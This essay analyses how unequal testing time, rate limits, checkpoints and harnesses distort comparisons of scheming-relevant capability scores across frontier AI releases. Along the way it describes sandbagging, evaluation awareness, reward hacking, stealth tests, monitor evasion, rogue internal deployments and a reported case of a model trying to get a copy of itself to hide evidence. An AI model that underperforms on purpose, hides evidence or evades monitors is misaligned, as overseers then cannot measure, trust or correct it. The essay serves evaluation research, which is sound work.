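# Unequal testing effort and access time when comparing scheming-relevant capabilities across frontier AI releases

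## What a capability score measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, release new models every few weeks or months. They test these models themselves and let outside organisations test some of them too. The results help determine what safeguards a model needs. When a new model scores higher than the one before it, most readers also take the difference as a measure of progress.

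A capability score depends on both the model and how it was tested. The prompts, the software through which the model acts, the computing budget and the deadline all change from one release to the next. A difference between two scores can therefore show a jump in ability that did not happen, or hide one that did. This problem applies to all capabilities, but it is most troublesome for those an AI would need to deceive its overseers, because a low score is the reassuring result and a hurried test also produces low scores.

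### Scheming, capability and propensity

Scheming means that an AI covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argue that a model needs two abilities before it can do severe harm this way. One is stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. The other is situational awareness, the ability to work out what it is and what setting it is running in, and to use that knowledge. In one of their stealth tests, the model makes to-do lists from a user's inbox while secretly trying to make the user miss a meeting, and it has to remove the evidence.

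A scheming-relevant capability is any ability that would help a model scheme, such as recognising a test, acting unnoticed or sabotaging work. Reasoning without writing it down also counts, because it would escape overseers who read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer or act.

Capability is whether a model can do something, whereas propensity is how often it does so unprompted. Phuong and colleagues measure only capability, by instructing the model to be stealthy or break rules and seeing how well it manages. They test this because a model that cannot scheme is safe from scheming whatever its propensity. Their safety case (a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm) holds as long as the model passes fewer than four of five stealth challenges or fewer than nine of eleven situational awareness challenges. They extend the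 argument to the tested model's immediate successors, but this extension is only as reliable as our knowledge of how much capability changes between releases.

Two of these abilities can make a test score misleading. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model with both could recognize a test of these abilities and deliberately score low on it.

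### The outside evaluators

Several organisations come up often in this field. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, to help assess the risk of humans losing control of them. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in tests for scheming. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for a range of serious risks.

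Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in earlier publications. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Scheming by American models is not on that list. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it has stopped publishing its research.

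Coverage is incomplete even when an evaluator publishes results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it is not a complete record of the most capable models. Its May 2026 version had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all notable releases.

### One evaluation, from checkpoint to publication

Pre-release testing starts when the developer gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during or after training. That checkpoint may differ from the model the public later gets. The access window, the time the evaluator has to run the model before release, varies a good deal between releases.

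A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. To carry out a task, it needs a harness, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. Many sources call this a scaffold. The model and harness together make an agent.

One of the tasks that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe is called munge_data. The agent gets example files that show the same data in two formats. It must infer the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. The task takes a skilled human 56 minutes. An agent might go about it like this: the model asks to open a file, the harness opens it and returns the contents, the model writes a script, the harness runs it, and the model reads the errors and tries again. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the amount of text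 it may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one.)

A model can fail at this in many ways even when it is able to succeed. The harness may cut off long files and lose the one example, near the end, that reveals an odd rule. The budget may run out one correction too early. Elicitation means finding and removing such obstacles so that the model performs as well as it can.

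METR describes evaluating a model in three stages. Staff first connect to the model and learn how it behaves, which for an unreleased model includes setting up access controls and debugging an unfamiliar interface. They then elicit its capabilities on a small "dev set" of tasks, where they choose a harness (candidates include general-purpose ones and developers' own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) and fix failures unrelated to ability. Finally, they move to the larger test set, which they keep separate so that nobody tunes the setup on the tasks that determine the score.

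METR launches six independent runs of each task in the test set, about a thousand runs in all. In theory these take a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart. They then check whether the token budget was large enough and search for reward hacks, which are runs where the model collected the points without doing the task as intended. Several people review the suspicious runs and agree on any scoring changes. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

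The result is a time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It does not describe how long the model itself works. Kwa and colleagues obtain it by fitting a curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, t is the time the task takes human experts, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates β and h for each agent. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), or 50%. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If o3's was five times shorter, the curve gives it a chance of about 64% on a typical 56-minute task.

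The method works less well on newer models. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In their report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

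METR publishes a time horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. When a review draws on a company's confidential information, the company may be able to restrict what is published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text but did neither. About two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Readers may therefore be unable to find out how a result was reached.

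### Score, capability and gap

The relation between all this work and the final number fits in one line:

M = C − G

M is the measured score. C is the model's capability under a reference elicitation, a stated level of testing effort. G is the elicitation gap, the difference between performance under the reference elicitation and the measured score. For two releases tested on the same tasks, with Δ standing for the change from the older to the newer:

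ΔM = ΔC − ΔG

A rise in the score can therefore come from a more capable model, a smaller gap, or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

C is defined relative to a reference because nobody can observe the best the model could possibly do. That maximum ranges over every prompt, harness and round of extra training, including ones that nobody has invented yet. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that a failure to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. One of its examples is CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that there will always be some further way to improve performance, so there is no clear point at which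 to stop eliciting.

An evaluator can pick a stopping point for testing and state it. A usable reference point would fix the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts, the expert time spent on tuning, and whether testers may fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). It also has to specify whether the score is an average or a best case. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that these call for different tests. Measuring an average takes many runs, while an agent's best performance may show up in a handful, particularly if a person steps in to clear obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

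Developers that name a reference level of testing effort tend to base it on an attacker. Google DeepMind uses the effort a motivated bad actor would make. Another developer's policy scales elicitation to the resources of the people the developer is worried about, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that the policy does not specify those resources. An attacker is the wrong reference for scheming. For misuse, an ability matters only if some human can elicit it, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes, but an AI acting on its own might use abilities that no tester managed to elicit. A more sensible reference would start from the tools, budget and freedom the model will have in actual use, and assume that the model is trying hard.

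Most published work omits the elicitation conditions behind a score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of academic papers that test language models. Of the full texts covering models with a switchable reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. The paper treats a capability claim without its elicitation conditions as a claim about a testing configuration, which seems right.

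Two hypothetical cases show what the gap can do to a comparison. All the numbers are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Hypothetical case | Quantity | Older model | Newer model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False jump | Capability C | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| | Gap G | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| | Score M | 40 | 57 | +17 |
| Hidden jump | Capability C | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| | Gap G | 5 | 20 | +15 |
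| | Score M | 55 | 55 | 0 |

Suppose that, in the false jump, the evaluator has three days with the older model and a poorly suited harness, then three weeks with the newer model and a harness made for it. The score rises by 17 points, 15 of which come from better testing. In the hidden jump, the evaluator has a mature setup for the older model and a rushed one for the newer model. The score stays the same despite a real gain of 15 points.

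Two models' scores can be compared fairly even if there is a large gap between measured and actual capability, as long as the gap is the same for both and therefore cancels. Kwa and colleagues rely on a similar cancellation when they trust the trend in time horizons more than any single model's horizon. All the models face the same tasks, so a batch that is too easy raises every estimate together. Gaps due to elicitation may not cancel, because testers choose and adjust the setup for each model. The usual error bars don't account for this. Kwa and colleagues compute theirs by resampling groups of tasks, then tasks, then runs, which captures chance variation in all three but not how the results would change with a different harness.

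Subtracting scores works well only if a point represents about the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale. Five points near the top of a test may represent more ability than five in the middle, and a model that already gets everything right has no room to show a gain. For time horizons, it is better to subtract logarithms, which expresses the gap as a ratio. If a model's measured time horizon is two hours and it would reach four under the reference elicitation, the gap is a factor of two.

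### Two lower bounds do not make a third

People in the field often describe a capability score as a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions. This is sound advice for a single model, but the difference between two models' scores is not a lower bound on progress, even if each score is a lower bound on that model's capability.

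Rearranging the relation gives

C₂ − C₁ = (M₂ − M₁) + (G₂ − G₁)

where 1 marks the older model and 2 the newer. That both scores are lower bounds tells us only that neither gap is negative. The older model's gap enters with a minus sign, so the larger it was, the less progress there has been, and nothing so far limits its size. In the false jump above, both scores were honest lower bounds. Their difference was 17 and the real gain was 2.

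A bound on the difference needs a ceiling on the gaps. If the older model's gap is at most g₁ and the newer one's at most g₂, then

M₂ − M₁ − g₁ ≤ C₂ − C₁ ≤ M₂ − M₁ + g₂

Suppose an evaluator is confident that neither gap exceeds 20 points. The true change behind the false jump could then be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 37, and the change behind the hidden jump anything from a loss of 20 to a gain of 20. To show that the newer model is more capable, the evaluator needs an upper bound on how far testing understated the older model's capability. Ruling out a dangerous jump requires the same bound for the newer model, which is usually the one evaluators had little time to test.

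Upper bounds on G are hard to establish. Testers can fine-tune a model on the task to look for hidden ability, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists mundane reasons why this might fall short. For example, the training may need more examples than the testers have, or the model may do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations. A reply in the forum thread *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* proposes a probabilistic standard instead of a strict guarantee, which involves estimating a range for the capability and acting if the top of the range crosses an agreed threshold. That seems a reasonable standard for g₁ and g₂ as well.

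Sandbagging makes this condition harder to meet. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves within its model that an AI able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability in question. More elicitation effort would not expose such an AI, though an evaluator able to draw finer distinctions might. Extra days of prompt-tuning would shrink the part of G caused by clumsy testing but not the part caused by sandbagging. In practice, evaluators look for other evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

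### When the relation fails

So far G has been zero or more, but cheating can make it negative. A model that finds the answer key, or edits the program that does the scoring, can score above its real capability, and M is then no longer a lower bound on anything of interest. Generous scoring by humans has a similar effect. METR's guide to testing autonomous AI systems warns that evaluators who dismiss genuine failures as spurious will overestimate the model. M can also exceed C without cheating or generous scoring, when testers put in more effort than the reference specifies. The score is then a valid measure for a higher reference.

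Extra testing effort can bring a capability score closer to the model's maximum, but propensity has no such maximum. A propensity test is meant to estimate how often a model would do something in actual use, and it can err in either direction. A provocative scenario raises the measured rate, while a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model sabotages its work in 2% of ordinary runs, and that testers rewrite the scenario until the figure is 40%. The new figure is the rate in a different situation and is no nearer the truth than 2%. Unequal effort still distorts comparisons, since a team that tries a thousand scenarios will generally find worse behaviour than a team that tries fifty. Extra effort approaches a maximum only if the question becomes the worst behaviour that testers can provoke, which is closer to a capability.

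## How long outside evaluators get, release by release

An outside evaluator usually gets a new model some days before launch and spends only part of that time testing it. The developer may end access early or swap in a new checkpoint partway through, and the evaluator has to stop running tasks in time to write up the results. METR received OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and finished testing on 9 September, and OpenAI launched the model on 12 September. A figure for METR's "access time" could therefore mean the nine days before launch or the six days of testing.

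miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected these dates and many others from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises anyone who needs verified figures to go to the original documents. The list leaves out releases with no published duration, so it may not represent usual practice.

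### The documented windows

The figures below are miclchen's, with two exceptions from 2026. METR (2026) itself reported the access window for Claude Opus 5.5, and METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation does not give the window's length. UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and US CAISI is the American centre now called CAISSI. SecureBio tests models for biological risks. A dash means the figures do not include a date of first access.

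| Evaluator | Model | First access to launch | Testing time | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | o1-preview, September 2024 | 9 days | 6 days | METR's report |
| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | — | Most of the work in one week | METR's report |
| METR | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | — | 7 days | System card |
| METR | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | — | 15 days, or three weeks | System card; METR's report |
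| METR | GPT-5, August 2025 | 28 days | Three weeks | METR's report |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 15 days | Two weeks | METR's report |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | — | No length in METR's summary | METR's summary |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | — | 10 business days | METR's summary |
| UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 days | Under a week | System card; Stein and colleagues |
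| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 11 days | 8 days | System card |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | — | 3 working days | System card |
| US CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | — | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | System card |
| US CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | — | One week | System card |
| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 days | Less than 12 days | System card; Apollo |
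| SecureBio | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | — | 8 days | System card |

The two figures for o3 probably agree. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so OpenAI may have counted working days where METR counted weeks.

Outside evaluators' testing time has both increased and decreased across releases. METR's grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. The same developer released all three models within five months. US CAISI had a week with both Opus models, so the two institutes' results for Opus 4.6 are based on different amounts of testing time.

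METR had two more weeks with o3 than with GPT-4.5, which could have contributed to a false jump in measured capability. It then had a third less time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than with GPT-5, which could have hidden a real increase. However, a shorter window doesn't always mean a larger elicitation gap. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on a kind of model it had already studied at length, so it could presumably reuse much of its earlier setup. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, in line with the existing trend, though with a wide range of 75 to 350 minutes.

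Access periods for the first ChatGPT-era models look much longer, but they are only loosely comparable with a week of automated agent runs. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its launch. These testers looked for problems by hand at different stages of training, and OpenAI did not say how long each of them had.

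METR's coverage of the most capable 2026 models is limited. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's model evaluations with their dates and has no entry for GPT-6 Astra, any Claude Fable model or any version of Gemini. UK AISI and Apollo Research did run alignment tests on Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The only Google model on miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from early 2024, whose outside testers had access for "a number of weeks".

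### Where the days go

METR's process usually takes one to two weeks. Some steps, such as debugging an unfamiliar interface and writing up the results, take about as long in a short access window as in a long one.

Small differences between short access windows matter more than they seem to, because connecting to the model, writing up the results and company review take time however long the window is. Suppose connecting takes two working days, and writing and review take another two. A ten-day window then leaves six days for tuning, running tasks and reading transcripts (the records of what the model did). A five-day window leaves one, so halving the window removes five sixths of the useful time.

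Developer review takes up some of the time before launch that evaluators could have spent testing, because text meant for the system card has to be finished by launch. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before launch. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it shared preliminary findings on 14 November, ten days after getting the first checkpoint and five days before launch. In both of METR's later OpenAI evaluations, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that the GPT-5.6 Sol review was about confidentiality, and METR changed no conclusions because of it. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, and METR signed off the final text for the system card.

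Evaluators who run short of time still have to connect to the model and run the main tasks to get a score, but they can skip much of the tuning, the diagnosis of failures and the repeat runs. The score will then probably be too low, as METR's first results for o1-preview were when it used a harness that suited the model badly. Evaluators can also easily skip reading transcripts, but any cheating they miss raises the score. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating.

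Designing new tests is even harder to fit in. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. In cybersecurity, new tests can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. An evaluator with a week is more likely to reuse last year's tests, including some that are too easy for the newest models.

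The French evaluation institute INESIA has published advice on what to do first when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should begin by working out which decision the result will inform. This is sensible for a single release, but it makes releases harder to compare, because a team that picks different tests for each decision will have fewer scores in common between models. Tests chosen this way can be quite specific. For Opus 5.5, METR used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

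### How rate limits shrink a window

Evaluators do most pre-release testing through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets them send text to a model on the developer's computers and get text back. The developer limits how much text can pass through per minute. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection, reach its limit quickly and can't run large or thorough evaluations before launch. Some told Axios that they now get days to study a model, down from weeks.

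The time needed for the main runs depends on the limit in a simple way:

D = N · k / (r · s)

The number of days an evaluator needs is the total number of tokens its runs use, divided by its share of the daily token limit. If METR's usual thousand or so runs each use two million tokens and the limit is 500,000 tokens a minute, an evaluator with the whole limit needs 2.8 days. If four testers share the limit equally, each needs 11 days, so the six days that METR had for o1-preview would not have been enough to finish the runs once.

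An evaluator with a low rate limit has to run fewer tasks, make fewer attempts at each or give the model a smaller token budget. Any of these can change the score or make it less certain. Two evaluators with the same seven-day window may have done very different amounts of testing, so a useful disclosure would give the rate limit and the total tokens used alongside the dates.

### The 20-day benchmark

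The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, describes an evaluation period of at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", as quoted by miclchen. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR (2025).

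Neither is a firm minimum. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the words "appropriate for most" leave room to argue that a particular test needs less. AEF-1 has no legal force, and its figure applies only to substantially novel systems. Exempting small updates to familiar models is reasonable, since they should need less work. But someone has to decide that an update is small before the evaluation starts, and the evaluation is done partly to find out how much the model has changed.

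Among the access periods in the table, only GPT-5's meets the benchmark of 20 business days, and only if every weekday between METR's first access and the launch is counted. The testing itself took three weeks, or 15 business days. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6. A developer could also meet the benchmark by giving evaluators a month of access over a slow connection, so the benchmark would be better if it also required a minimum amount of compute.

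EU law goes further on the European Commission's own evaluations of AI models. The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules would spell this out. The Commission could get a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), inspect the systems the model runs on and have any level of access that the developer's employees have. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supports this access because API tests alone cannot reveal some risks. But these powers would belong to the Commission and would not give METR or Apollo more testing time.

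### What evaluators can see

Which checkpoint evaluators get matters as much as how long they have it. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one released, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in its eight days, and Apollo received a second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. Further training can make the released model more capable than the version tested, and the score then understates what the release can do. Training can also make a model more cautious, and it may then refuse tasks it is able to do. If the older model's score comes from an early checkpoint and the newer model's from a final one, the difference between the scores includes the effect of any changes in the last weeks of the older model's training.

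Safety restrictions have a similar effect, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores the same as one that can't write it. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and what it called a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. METR also had a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex harness, which should save time at the start of the window. It could read the raw chain of thought too, which later helps evaluators tell whether a failure was a real limit, a broken tool or deliberate underperformance. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which would call for quite different responses in tests of scheming ability.

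Evaluators can learn things from a developer that no amount of API testing would reveal. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR didn't regard any of its own time-horizon estimates for the model as robust, so it used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond others. This was probably the best judgement available, but it depended on OpenAI's own testing, including its choices of prompts and harnesses.

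### Months inside the companies

METR has also tried longer evaluations with deeper access that aren't timed to model releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they use and monitor AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

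A short API test could have helped with only part of that question, because it can show what a model is able to do, but whether an agent would get away with something depends on the company's monitoring. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which METR staff tried to get past the internal systems that monitor AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. METR had at least as long with GPT-5, so these exercises differed mostly in the access METR had.

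For the risk report, METR assessed four companies in a four-week window, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR allowed redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. The report is therefore much more useful for judging risk across the industry than for identifying which company has the most advanced model.

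METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, took longer still. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

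METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration came from better measurement. METR's eleven weeks at the company did not resolve this question, because more time with current models does little to make scores from two years ago more accurate.

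Inside access can also lead an evaluator to disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, with its 10 business days of API access, took place during the same eleven weeks as the review and dealt with the same subject. This matters when comparing it with METR's earlier API tests, because the team may have known far more about Anthropic than before.

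Anthropic made this kind of access more regular in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The November assessment, which started two months before the announcement, ran under broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

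### Why windows are short

Anthropic's main stated reason for limiting what it shares is that some information about a model could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be attacked. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Secrecy is a good reason to be careful about who gets deep access, but a weaker reason to give a trusted evaluator three days instead of twenty with the same API, since most of the risk comes from granting access at all.

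The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to the work of companies' internal teams, to be used where appropriate. On this view, a short access window is less worrying because the developer has already done the main evaluation and the outsider only confirms it or adds expertise. This reasoning holds if the outsider can check the internal results, but it holds less well if the outsider has to produce an independent score in a week, using a harness not previously used with the model.

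Companies also have a commercial reason to keep access short. Evaluators can't test the release version until it exists, and each day of testing after that delays the launch unless other preparations take as long. Axios describes American companies as racing to get models to market. Outside testers had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, an arrangement Anthropic described as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

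Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the underlying problem is that access is voluntary. Evaluators have to stay on a company's good side, and he sees short windows, limited APIs and expensive benchmarks as consequences of that. METR supports him on the first point, writing in its account of its risk report that the need for good working relationships affected both the option to withdraw silently and how hard it pushed back on redactions. His explanation accounts for short windows less fully. A legal right to test would give evaluators more bargaining power, but someone would still have to decide how long a launch should wait for them, and a rule that set the number of days but not the rate limits might change little.

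### Testing during training

Some evaluators think it is a mistake to concentrate on the period before launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm, because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or the company's own tests. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. METR made a similar argument in a January 2025 post, which said that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

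The case for giving evaluators access during training is particularly strong for scheming. In discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that further training might teach models to evade monitoring more successfully, so that bad behaviour would continue undetected. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to internal systems and is impossible in a traditional pre-release evaluation. An evaluator who followed the model through training would at least have a chance to see whether the behaviour stopped or the model got better at hiding it.

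Earlier testing would also help with the measurement problem. An evaluator could connect to the model, adapt the harness and find broken tasks weeks before the final checkpoint arrived, then spend the last few days running tests that already worked, so differences in the length of the final window would matter less. The drawbacks are more checkpoints to track, more people with access to unfinished models and the temptation to report an early version's score as if it described the release. An evaluator would still need to repeat at least the main tests on the final model. Chan doubts that earlier testing, tighter isolation or better monitoring will be enough, because it is hard for people to securely contain something much smarter than they are.

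## Prompts and harnesses built for earlier models

A harness that suits one model may suit the next one badly, so testing both with the same setup can leave them with different elicitation gaps. An evaluator with a week to test a new model still has good reason to reuse the prompts and harness from the last release, because they already work and using the same software for both models looks fair.

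### How a harness turns a model into an agent

The loop of actions described earlier starts with a prompt that states the task, lists the tools and explains how to call them. The model must write each tool call, such as a request to run a command, in a fixed format so the harness can recognize it. The harness adds the command's output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model.

A model retains nothing between requests, so the only task history it can use is what the harness sends or has arranged for the developer's servers to keep. A long task eventually produces more text than the model can process at once, so the harness has to delete or summarise some of it. Some harnesses also end the run when a reply contains no tool call, on the assumption that the model has finished.

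ReAct is about the simplest harness of this type. The model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. METR has made most of its time horizon measurements with either ReAct or a more elaborate harness called Triframe, which sends the model several requests for every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others each propose an action, and a further group compares and rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. On the munge_data task, ReAct would run the first conversion script the model wrote, while Triframe would choose from several.

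### How a new model can fit badly

Some mismatches between a harness and a model are ordinary software faults. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with the same evaluation software, which Starace had to patch because it could not yet combine Gemini's own search tool with other tools. When METR tried two unfamiliar harnesses, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. Such faults look like the model's own failures until someone reads the transcripts.

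In METR's tests with OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5 often ended a run with a short report that offered further help to a non-existent user. This works in a product where a person reads the report and replies, but in an automated test nobody replies, so any work the model offered to do stays undone.

Prompts can also stay in use after newer models have lost the weaknesses they were written for. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs of two OpenAI models by cause. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets are not perfectly comparable. A sensible prompt for GPT-4 would have told it to drop an approach that kept failing. The same advice might have made o1 give up too early even more often, which was already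 its most common failure.

A harness tuned on the older model puts the newer one at a disadvantage. The newer model has the advantage if the evaluator reruns an older model in a harness designed recently for current models, or if the older score came from an earlier, cruder harness and has not been updated. ΔG, as defined earlier, is positive in the first case, which hides progress, and negative in the other two, which exaggerates it.

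Even models of about the same age can need different harnesses. METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, and its preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct. Using either harness for both models would put one of them at a disadvantage.

### Evidence from 2024 and 2025

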